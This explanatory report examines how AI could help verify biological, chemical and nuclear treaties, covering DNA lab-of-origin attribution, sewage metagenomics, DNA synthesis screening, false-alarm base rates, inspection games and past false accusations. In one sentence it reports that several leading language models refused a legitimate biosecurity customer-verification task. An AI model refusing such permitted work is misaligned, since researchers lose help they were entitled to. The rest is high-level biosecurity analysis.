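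Negotiators made more progress from 17 to 21 August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States again questioned the words "legally-binding", while India asked for any verification to treat all members equally. On the last morning, a Dutch diplomat presented a compromise on the new group's topics. An automatic United Nations transcript shows that these follow Article I: prohibited activities, biological agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. Delegates accepted this wording, which settled most of the list but not the dispute over legally binding measures.

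By the end of the session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the report, formally or informally, according to a second United Nations transcript. That figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because any state could still withdraw its support if delegates failed to agree on the rest. Some of the hardest disputes had little to do with verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers. Some states want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. A dispute over export licences could therefore block the creation of the verification group.

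Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". States had not adopted the report when the working group's final five-day session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to reach consensus by the end of the week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He also noted that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports.

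The members planned to choose dates for the 2027 Review Conference, which would consider the report, at their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December. Even if that conference approved the new group, formal verification would be years away, because under the October 2025 draft the group would report to the following review conference, due in 2032. But the chairman suggested in August that the 2027 conference might put some of the report's decisions into effect immediately. States could also start a voluntary AI trial without waiting for either conference.

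If the negotiations fail, governments may turn to another agreement. Guthrie reports that some delegates are already asking whether a different forum might work better. He considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice. It could be used to investigate alleged attacks. But it does not ban states from developing or storing the weapons, so inspectors or an AI system would have little basis for checking laboratories before an attack.

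## How well can AI detect illicit biological work from genetic evidence?

AI can often work out which laboratory designed a piece of engineered DNA, but only if its training data include enough of that laboratory's earlier work, and a secret weapons laboratory would have published none. AI can also help search sewage for unusual microbes and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These methods are useful against outbreaks and terrorists but reveal little about whether a government is complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The uses of AI that US officials presented in Geneva in December 2025 included attribution, incident detection and DNA screening.

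### Spotting engineered DNA

A microbe's genome is a long string written in four chemical letters, called bases. An investigator with an unfamiliar microbe first needs to know whether anyone has altered this string. Some changes are obvious, such as the addition of a whole gene from another species, while others replace only a few letters.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), current detectors for pathogens usually specialise in one kind of genetic change, such as a large inserted gene, and struggle to detect others. The databases of natural sequences used for training also contain mislabelled engineered ones, so software may learn to treat some engineering as natural.

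False alarms are also a problem. In its developers' test on DNA from natural yeast strains, the detection tool *Synsor* wrongly labelled 16 of 517 stretches (3.1%) as engineered. That rate is low for a single stretch, but a genome contains many. Each of the four natural data sets had at least three flagged stretches, so an investigator who treated one flag as proof would have called all four engineered.

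### Tracing a design to its laboratory

Once investigators know that someone engineered a microbe, they can look for clues to who did it. Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, so they choose which "promoter" to use (the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on), how to join the pieces, and which of several equivalent DNA sequences to use for the same protein. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* explains that training, experience, habit and resources influence these choices, which together form a signature. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, found that often no single choice identifies the laboratory. Few laboratories make the same combination of choices, even though each choice may be common.

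Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, trained a classifier to recognise these combinations. They used 81,834 plasmids, small DNA molecules that engineers use to carry genes into cells. Scientists at 3,751 laboratories had deposited the plasmids with Addgene, a repository that shares them with other researchers. The system works in four steps:

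1. Software finds the pair of neighbouring letters that occurs most often and replaces it with a new symbol. It repeats this until it has a vocabulary of 1,000 "words", some of which match familiar parts such as pieces of promoters.
2. A neural network reads 100 random stretches of a plasmid, word by word. It can learn connections between features that are far apart.
3. The network also receives six simple facts about the plasmid, such as the temperature at which its host grows and which antibiotics it resists.
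4. The system averages the results and gives each laboratory a probability of being the designer.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors in identifying which laboratory each plasmid came from. The researchers tested it on plasmids they had held back from training. They also excluded from the test any plasmids related to those used in training, because the network could have scored well by recognising near copies.

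The network ranked the correct laboratory first for 70.1% of the plasmids (top-1 accuracy) and among its first ten choices for 84.7% (top-10 accuracy). In 2020, 299 teams entered a public competition that used the same data. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winners did much better than the network, and that averaging the predictions of the four prizewinning teams improved the results slightly more.

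| System | Laboratories in the data | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt, 2018 | 2,230 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues, 2020 | 3,751 | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Competition winner, 2020 | 3,751 | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 3,751 | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The last three systems could name only 1,313 of the 3,751 laboratories. The others had each deposited fewer than ten plasmids, too few to learn from, so the researchers pooled them in a category called "Unknown Engineered". Competitors could raise their scores by routinely including this category among their ten choices, and many did, but doing so added less than one percentage point to the leading teams' results.

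A ranking can also help clear suspects. Crook and colleagues calculated that the combined system would have to list its top 177 of the 1,314 categories to include the right answer 99% of the time. Investigators could therefore set aside most of the laboratories with some confidence, but would still have a lot of work to do on the rest.

Investigators also need to know how much weight to give a result. If a system is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be correct. The confidence of Alley and colleagues' system differed from its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, and a simple correction reduced the gap to 1.6 points. For three of the four prizewinning systems, the average gap was 23.5 points. The competition rewarded them only for ranking the right laboratory in their top ten, so their rankings are more reliable than their stated confidence.

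Later work has made attribution possible with less data. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (2021) describes a system that maps each plasmid close to the laboratory that probably designed it. The correct laboratory was among the system's top ten predictions 90% of the time, and 76% of the time with only a tenth of the sequences. Another system, PlasmidHawk, ranks the correct laboratory first 76% of the time and identifies the pieces of DNA behind each answer, so an expert can check whether a piece is distinctive or, for example, comes from contamination common to many laboratories. A government accused of making a weapon would probably ask for this kind of explanation.

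### Laboratories missing from the data

All these figures come from tests in which the right answer was one of the choices. Such a system cannot identify a laboratory that was not in its training data. At best it will select "Unknown Engineered", and at worst it will select an innocent laboratory with similar habits.

Alley and colleagues tested a related case by designing a plasmid from parts that two known laboratories had made. The system gave "Unknown Engineered" a probability of about 35%, one of the source laboratories about 3% and the other 0.3%. But when the researchers ran the system on short stretches of the plasmid, each laboratory's probability peaked around the part that laboratory had made. The system could therefore provide leads even when it could not name the designer. However, scientists routinely reuse each other's published parts, so finding a laboratory's work in a weapon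 would not show that the laboratory had helped to make it.

Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens at high containment are notably absent from repositories such as Addgene, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. These laboratories matter most for arms control. The Bulletin suggests collecting their engineered sequences, but the collection would itself be a security risk, and governments might have to run it in secret. Secret laboratories would presumably not contribute at all.

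A model that cannot identify a secret laboratory might still identify its country. Alley and colleagues trained one model to separate American plasmids from foreign ones, which it did correctly 84.2% of the time. A second model chose among 33 other countries and was right for 75.8% of plasmids. This approach could work on a secret laboratory if it shares design habits with open ones in the same country. That is plausible, because scientists in one country often train together, but nobody appears to have tested it on a secret programme, and a programme could hire people who trained abroad. The second model also did worse on countries with few published designs, which could include some of the most secretive ones.

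Attribution systems also need to work on whole pathogens, but most have been trained only on plasmids. Few engineered pathogen genomes are public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests starting with viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes but not reproduce. Addgene holds just over 1,000 of them, and a good system would need 10 to 100 times as many. Even with enough data, some engineering leaves no trace in the sequence, and a state could incriminate another laboratory by imitating its style.

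In the best-known case involving genetic evidence, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The investigation lasted nearly a decade and cost about $100 million, but the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. Sequencing is far cheaper today, but Alley and colleagues advise investigators to rely almost entirely on human expertise when their tools are only 70% accurate.

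### Searching sewage for new pathogens

Attribution requires a sample, so somebody has to notice the microbe first. Most tests look for one pathogen at a time and would miss a new one. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* describes the alternative, metagenomic sequencing, which breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample and reads the fragments. Software then matches the fragments to known organisms and sets aside those it cannot identify. Sewage is a convenient sample because it contains material from a whole city.

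According to *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection*, software can identify a possible threat in two ways. It can look for suspicious sequences, such as a virus joined to DNA that engineers commonly use, or for a sequence that becomes steadily more common, as a pathogen's would during an epidemic. The second approach could detect a completely unfamiliar organism, but it needs repeated sewage samples, and ordinary changes in the sewage can hide the trend.

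How much sequencing this takes depends on how rare the pathogen's fragments are:

expected fragments from the pathogen = total fragments read × pathogen's share of the sample

Detecting a virus earlier, when fewer people are infected, costs more because it requires more sequencing. Suppose a virus supplies one fragment in 100 million when a certain number of people are infected. Reading a billion fragments, which now costs less than $1,000, would find about ten from the virus. If only a tenth as many people were infected, the same amount of sequencing would find one on average, and more than a third of samples would yield none. Finding ten again would cost up to $10,000 per sample. These figures exclude the cost of collecting and preparing samples and analysing the data.

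The pathogen's share of the sample varies greatly between viruses. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimated it for 11 viruses by combining data from four sequencing studies with estimates of how many people were infected. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), the monitoring project that produced the research, has found the COVID-19 virus highly detectable and cold viruses harder to detect. The method therefore has no single sensitivity figure, and nobody can know in advance how detectable a new pathogen will be.

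By November 2025, the Observatory was sampling sewage at 31 sites in 19 cities and collecting 400 to 800 nasal swabs a week. Aircraft sewage is another option, because long-distance travellers can spread a disease quickly. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that detection can depend less on whose waste is in the sample than on how much the other microbes in it obscure the viruses. Testing arriving flights might reveal an outbreak that another country has not reported, without needing that country's permission.

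Telling whether an outbreak is natural is much harder. *Comparison of three next-generation sequencing platforms for metagenomic sequencing* describes a test in which researchers gave anthrax bacteria a gene for a red fluorescent protein, added the bacteria to human blood, and sequenced everything in the blood to look for the gene. They did not find it. The gene made up only about one five-thousandth of the bacterium's genome, so nearly all the bacterial fragments came from other parts of the genome. A simulation showed that 1,000 fragments from the bacterium would give about a one-in-three chance of finding such a gene, and that finding it reliably would take 10,000. Five of the six samples had far fewer than 1,000.

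Newer software can start from a single suspicious fragment and reconstruct the genome around it. When the Nucleic Acid Observatory tested such software in 2025, it worked very well on a sequence that combined part of the COVID-19 virus with a plasmid. But scientists make such combinations for ordinary research, so finding one in sewage does not imply a weapons programme. The method would not help if an attacker released an unmodified pathogen, because its genome would look natural.

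### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening is meant to prevent a biological attack by stopping people from buying the DNA they would need to carry it out. Many companies make DNA to order from sequences that laboratories send them online. Software compares each order with sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

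Screening software does well on clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Six screening tools examined 999 short sequences, about half of them from controlled pathogens. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and correctly classified at least 97% of the whole set. A majority vote among the six would have classified every sequence correctly.

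Most mistakes came from disagreements about definitions. The tools had different reference databases, and experts do not always agree on whether a gene contributes to disease or only keeps the microbe alive. About half of the false alarms involved a harmless, standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that has dangerous relatives. NIST had chosen unambiguous sequences, so real orders are likely to be harder to screen. Dangerous orders are also far rarer in practice than in the test, so most flags will concern legitimate customers.

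In 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) showed that AI-designed sequences had exposed gaps in screening software. The researchers warned the software's developers before publishing, and several developers updated their tools. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Sequences Expose Screening Weaknesses as Stanford Validates Bacteriophage Genomes* reports that the updated tools detected roughly 97% of the potentially working sequences. Google DeepMind has since developed a way to put a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. This could help companies recognise such designs, but only if the designer uses a tool that adds the watermark.

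Checking customers costs far more than checking sequences, because someone has to look up each customer's employer, publications and any sanctions. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models with web search on this work. On 41 customer profiles, the best model was right 90.2% of the time and human experts 89.0%, which is not a meaningful difference. Using AI reduced the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, and the lower figure includes the time of a person who made the final decision.

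The result is encouraging for routine checks, but the profiles belonged to real scientists whom the researchers had found through publications, patents and news reports. The test therefore showed how well AI can confirm a real scientist's background but didn't measure its ability to detect an impostor. The researchers also had to exclude several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because the models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds.

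### How many companies screen

Screening software makes little difference if DNA suppliers do not use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it. But the paper also cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent genetic material from a dangerous virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, notes that experts hotly debated the method of a 2025 study of this kind, but that several unpublished studies also found current screening inadequate.

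IFP modelled what share of suppliers would need to screen to deter or catch an attacker. Raising the share from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, because the attacker could still easily find a supplier that did not screen. The benefits grew quickly above 50% to 60%, and IFP recommends aiming for 80%. The exact figure depends on assumptions about how attackers behave, particularly whether they can tell which suppliers screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, November 2026) repeats the 80% target for 2030 and also calls for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

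The United States moved towards these targets on 5 November 2026. Under a new policy, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen orders and customers. The policy will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026). The government gave NIST much of the work of implementing the policy but not enough money to do it. Privately funded buyers are exempt, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them.

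Other countries are further behind. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the European Union to adopt a binding law in 2027, while Britain has only voluntary guidance. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have promised to screen orders. This is a large gap, since a third of the companies able to make gene-length DNA are in China, by IFP's estimate.

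### Using genetic evidence against a state

DNA screening does little to constrain a government, which can make its own DNA or order its companies to fill a request. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that benchtop machines already allow some DNA to be made without commercial screening. Screening mainly constrains individuals and small groups, and IFP designed its plan with them in mind. Screening is relevant to compliance in a narrower way, because the biological treaty also requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making these weapons. A screening law would be evidence that a government takes this duty seriously.

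Sewage monitoring would usually detect a state's biological weapon only after an attack or a leak had infected people. Sampling the drains of a suspected laboratory would require access, and might still find nothing because a well-run laboratory sterilises its waste.

Detection and attribution bear most directly on state compliance, and their value depends on where the sample comes from. If a new disease appears and nobody knows its source, attribution could suggest which laboratories or countries to investigate first. If inspectors take a sample inside a laboratory, they already know whose it is, so they would learn more by comparing its genome with the strains the state says it keeps there.

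Suppose inspectors could visit the undeclared factory in Karsia, the fictional country with the unexplained fermenters. Finding an animal vaccine strain in a tank would support Karsia's explanation, even if software flagged the strain as engineered, because many vaccine strains are engineered. Finding an engineered human pathogen that Karsia had never mentioned would be much more serious. Karsia could still say it was testing defences, and the genome would not show how much of the pathogen the factory had made or why.

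## How often would an AI verifier be wrong, and what would its errors cost?

Most of an AI verifier's flags would probably be false alarms, even if the system made few mistakes, because a small error rate across thousands of lawful sites would produce more flags than the few illicit sites would. The harm depends on how governments respond to them. People have made serious errors of this kind without AI, with consequences ranging from diplomatic protests to the invasion of Iraq.

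### Why most flags would be false

Suppose an inspectorate uses AI to screen 10,000 sites, including 10 where banned work takes place. If the system flags 90% of the illicit sites and 1% of the lawful ones, it will catch nine illicit sites but also flag about 100 lawful ones. Inspectors who visited all of the roughly 109 flagged sites would find violations at nine, or about 8%.

The calculation is simpler in odds:

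odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before a flag, the odds that a given site is illicit are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The detection rate is 90 times the false-alarm rate, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 11. A flagged site is much more likely to be illicit than one picked at random, but a flag is far from proof.

If the inspectorate ran a second test of equal quality on the 109 flagged sites, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag about eight of the nine illicit sites and only one of the 100 lawful ones. A site flagged by both tests would have about an 89% chance of being illicit. But the inspectorate would miss about two of the ten illicit sites instead of one.

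These results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all examined sites that are real violations.

| Illicit sites among 10,000 | Chance that one flag is right | Chance that a site is illicit if two independent tests flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 8% | 89% |
| 100 | 48% | 99% |

Nobody knows the true base rate of secret work on any of the three kinds of weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear cases of secret nuclear work that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The count cannot include any programme still hidden.

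Extra tests add little if they make the same errors as the first. Suppose an inspectorate buys two image classifiers trained on the same photographs, and both tend to mistake pesticide plants for chemical weapons plants. If the second classifier flags all nine illicit sites but also repeats 80 of the first one's 100 false alarms, only 10% of the sites flagged by both are illicit. Two flags would look like strong confirmation but would be only slightly more reliable than one.

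A different kind of evidence, such as trade records or a soil sample, is more likely to be independent. But one innocent fact can still cause several flags, as the possible vaccine factory did in the Karsia example.

### When the risk of detection deters cheating

A verification system is supposed to discourage violations as well as find them. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 1960s using inspection games, models of an inspector and an inspected party whose interests conflict. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives a condition under which a state that cares only about its own payoff will comply.

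Let G be what the state gains from cheating undetected, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. A state that cheats can expect G(1 − p) − Lp. Let a be the probability that an honest state suffers a false alarm, and C the cost to it of the resulting accusation. A state that complies can expect −aC. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

p ≥ (G + aC) ÷ (G + L)

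Suppose a state gains 10 units if it cheats undetected, loses 30 if it is caught cheating, and loses 20 if it is falsely accused. Without false alarms, inspectors would need to detect cheating 25% of the time to deter it. If an honest state had a 10% chance of being falsely accused, inspectors would need to detect cheating 30% of the time.

False alarms make cheating harder to deter, because a state that expects to be accused whether or not it complies has less to lose by cheating.

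The probability a applies to a whole state, so a low error rate per site is misleading. If a state has 100 lawful sites and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the state has a 63% chance of at least one. If every alarm led to an accusation, inspectors would need to detect 57% of cheating to deter it, more than twice the share needed without false alarms.

Inspectors could avoid false alarms by demanding very strong evidence before flagging a site, but they would then miss most violations. The table shows this trade-off for an imaginary detector. It uses the same gains and losses and treats each state as a single site.

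| Evidence needed for a flag | False-alarm rate | Violations detected | Detection needed to deter | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.1% | 6% | 25% | No |
| Strong | 1% | 20% | 26% | No |
| Moderate | 5% | 44% | 28% | Yes |
| Weak | 20% | 74% | 35% | Yes |

In Avenhaus's model, the inspector does best with the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters cheating, but must announce this rate in advance and convincingly commit to it. Checking an honest state can produce only false alarms, so without this commitment, an inspector who trusted the state would prefer to skip the check, and the state could then cheat safely.

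A fixed limit on false alarms can also help a country cheat. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines detectors for checking that nobody has diverted nuclear fuel from a military vessel, with false alarms limited to 5%. The inspected country could choose an arrangement that forced inspectors to set their alarm threshold as high as possible to stay within that limit, which would make them less likely to detect a diversion.

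Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, found that false alarms make lawful behaviour harder to secure but barely change the best dates for inspections, so planners can ignore them when setting dates. Their model assumes that inspectors clear up each false alarm and that its cost is small compared with the gain from cheating. These assumptions are reasonable at a nuclear plant, where a false alarm may mean measuring some material again, but much less so if governments announce the alarm publicly.

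A verifier can also deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts. In the example without false alarms, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a different kind of agreement, similarly finds that a 32% chance of detection can be enough to deter a secret breach.

These figures help explain the trade-offs, but nobody can measure G, L or C for a real government. A leader who thinks the country's survival depends on a bomb may accept almost any risk. The IAEA's 2022 glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that better detection should increase it.

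### Targets for detection and false alarms

The IAEA sets numerical goals for detection. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, explains that an advisory group proposed goals in 1977 for how much missing material inspectors should be able to detect, how quickly they should detect it, how likely they should be to do so, and how often they could raise a false alarm. The agency accepted the figures as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

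The amount is a "significant quantity", roughly enough nuclear material that a state might be able to make a bomb. The time goals depend on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make weapon parts | IAEA detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
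| Unused compounds of these materials | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The agency can allow more time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. Cochran objects that the goal for metal already allows more time than a state would need to make the parts, and that even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy.

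Targets for detection probability vary with the task. According to Allison and Herzog, IAEA guidance sets a target of about 90% for significant diversions of material, and the test-ban organisation aims for at least 90% for explosions of 1,000 tonnes. The IAEA's glossary gives an example in which inspectors checking fresh reactor fuel have a 50% chance of finding a gross defect.

A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one measurement can be far too high for a global search. If the imaginary system that screens 10,000 sites had a 5% false-alarm rate, like the naval detector, it would wrongly flag about 500 sites, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag ten sites, and nearly half its flags would be right. Developers therefore need to know how many sites an AI tool will examine before they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate.

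### Three accusations and their costs

People, not AI, made the errors in the best-known false or disputed accusations about these weapons. In the 1997 Kara Sea case, a computer got the most important fact right within about an hour.

On 16 August 1997, sensors recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Two days later, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told senior officials that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test. The US government summoned the Russian ambassador to complain. But the tremor was under the sea, about 130 km from the test site, and was almost certainly an earthquake.

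Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reconstructed how this happened. Computers at a monitoring centre near Washington used signals from five sites to place the tremor well out to sea. A committee of government specialists then discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden, saying the sensors there were poorly calibrated. It concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but might have been at the test site. The alert left out this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

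The analysts had reason to be suspicious. Satellite photographs showed equipment going into holes at the test site and cables leading to nearby buildings, as before past tests. The CIA later still believed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments there that month. But the tremor, which the analysts had taken as confirmation of their suspicions, was apparently unrelated to those experiments.

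According to *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (Richards and Kim, 1997), the seismic evidence pointed clearly to an earthquake. At a station in Finland, the gap between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer than for an explosion at the test site, so the tremor must have been further from the station than the test site was. The P waves were also weak compared with the S waves, and a smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as often happens after an earthquake.

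The US government took more than two months to correct the mistake and rule out a nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Even then, the CIA said in a statement (1997) that experts could not be certain whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russia denied the charge and demanded an apology.

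The accusation also made the test-ban treaty look harder to verify. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published an article predicting that the accusation would play a key role in the US debate over ratification. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, though the false alarm was only one of many possible influences on the vote. Richards and Kim drew the opposite conclusion from the event, because sensors had detected and located a very small tremor without difficulty.

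The "yellow rain" case is still in dispute. In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced evidence that communist forces were using fungal toxins in South-East Asia, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying them. Refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill, and an American laboratory had reported finding toxins on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

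The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists later found that the yellow spots on many samples consisted largely of pollen. They argued that the spots were wild honeybee droppings, which can fall in showers. Other laboratories mostly failed to confirm the toxins. The US government never withdrew the charge, and some researchers still defend it.

If Meselson was right, the main error was that investigators had too few samples from places where nobody had reported an attack to tell whether the spots were unusual. Anomaly detection software would have the same weakness if its training data did not cover ordinary conditions in the region. The Soviet Union stood accused of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and there was no inspectorate to settle the charge.

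The most harmful case was Iraq. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was still trying to build nuclear ones. The United States and its allies invaded in March. A US-led search, the Iraq Survey Group, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The invasion began years of war in which more than 100,000 people died.

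The Iraq case involved several kinds of error. Much of the support for the claim that Iraq had biological weapons came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Analysts concluded that aluminium tubes meant for rockets were for uranium centrifuges. Documents about a uranium deal with Niger were forged, as the IAEA told the Security Council about two weeks before the invasion. US analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which also inclined them to see missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

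AI might have helped with parts of this, for example by noticing how many reports relied on Curveball. But it might also have summarised those reports as agreement among many sources. Better analysis might not have stopped the war, since governments went ahead after the IAEA had exposed the forgeries and while inspectors were asking for more time.

### How violations escape detection

Missed violations are harder to study than false alarms, because when cheating succeeds there is no record of the error. Developers can measure how many known violations a tool finds, but a tool trained on those may be worst at finding programmes that were better hidden.

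The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might conceal a diversion of nuclear material, including falsifying records, tampering with cameras, replacing missing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant while inspectors count. Software that only checks whether records agree with each other would accept a consistent set of false ones. Inspectors have other defences, such as random visits at short notice and simultaneous inspections of plants that might lend each other material.

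Ordinary measurement error can also hide a diversion. Cochran uses the example of a small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The plant handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, and the fuel is 1% plutonium, so 800 kg of plutonium passes through it annually. Its accounts typically differ from the measured amount by 0.5% to 1%, or 4 to 8 kg, and 8 kg is a significant quantity. AI might detect a suspicious pattern in these differences, but it could not reliably distinguish a small diversion from random error without better measurements or other evidence.

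### Forged and flooded evidence

Searches of public information face another difficulty, because anyone can add to what the software reads, including a state that wants to hide its own work or incriminate a rival. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt* warns that generative AI makes fabrication easier and detection harder. (OSINT is open-source intelligence, or research using public information.)

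Forged evidence is most damaging when it appears to come from several independent sources. Dekens describes how one unsupported claim can spread through posts, articles and translations in *Evidence Poisoning*, a guide for analysts that The Trench republished in July 2026 because of its relevance to the chemical and biological treaties. Someone who finds five versions of the claim may believe that five sources confirm it. An AI summary can make this worse by leaving out where each version came from.

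In the earlier calculation, five copies of one claim count as a single test because they share the same error. Analysts therefore need to trace each item to its origin and count the origins. Genuine material can also mislead them, because a tool that only checks images for alterations would pass a real photograph of an explosion labelled with a false date or location.

Flooding the system with false evidence is a danger even if none of it convinces anyone. Suppose inspectors can investigate only 50 of the 109 flagged sites. If they choose at random, they will find about four violations. If false material causes the system to flag another 200 lawful sites, the same 50 investigations will find only one or two. The system would still have flagged nine of the ten illicit sites, but inspectors would not reach most of them.

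Inspectorates can reduce this risk by giving more weight to evidence they collect themselves. The IAEA says most of the information it uses comes from states' declarations and its own verification work, and that it validates everything it collects. But public evidence matters most for undeclared sites, where inspectors have no seals, cameras or measurements of their own.

### A race between hiding and detecting

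AI may also help states hide weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the scarce experts a nuclear programme needs, and that 3D printing and design software could reduce its need for large factories and foreign suppliers. They expect these tools to improve steadily because companies have commercial reasons to develop them. Detection, however, has usually improved in steps, often after a crisis, because inspectorates need money, testing and their members' consent.

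Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference between two scores, one for the ability to hide a nuclear programme and the other for the ability to detect it. In 2025 they set hiding at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. The hiding score then rises quickly at first and levels off at 120. The detection score rises by 5 points after three years and by another 4 after seven. The model converts the index into a chance of detection:

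chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

If the scores are equal, the chance of detection is 55%. It never falls below 10%, because even a very well-hidden programme might come to light through luck or a defector. The model assumes that states begin one secret programme every 20 years on average, and adds up how many would escape detection over ten years.

Allison and Herzog tested three speeds at which hiding might improve. They also tested an ambitious programme of three large detection upgrades, starting in the first year, and a version in which more states try to build a bomb once hiding has a big advantage.

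| How quickly the hiding score initially doubles | Usual detection upgrades | Large upgrades | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About every 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| About every 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| About every 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The figures are the expected numbers of undetected attempts in ten years. If hiding improves at a slow or moderate rate, large detection upgrades make a big difference. If it improves at the fastest rate, the upgrades hardly help unless more states respond to the opportunity, and even then the risk remains high. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would need to control the technologies that help proliferators and reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

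They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not a forecast, and the numbers they chose largely determine several of the results. With one attempt every 20 years and at least a 10% chance of detection, the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade cannot exceed 0.45 unless more states start trying. The fastest case gives 0.40, close to that maximum, mostly because of the assumed rate of attempts and the assumption that detection quickly falls almost to the 10% minimum.

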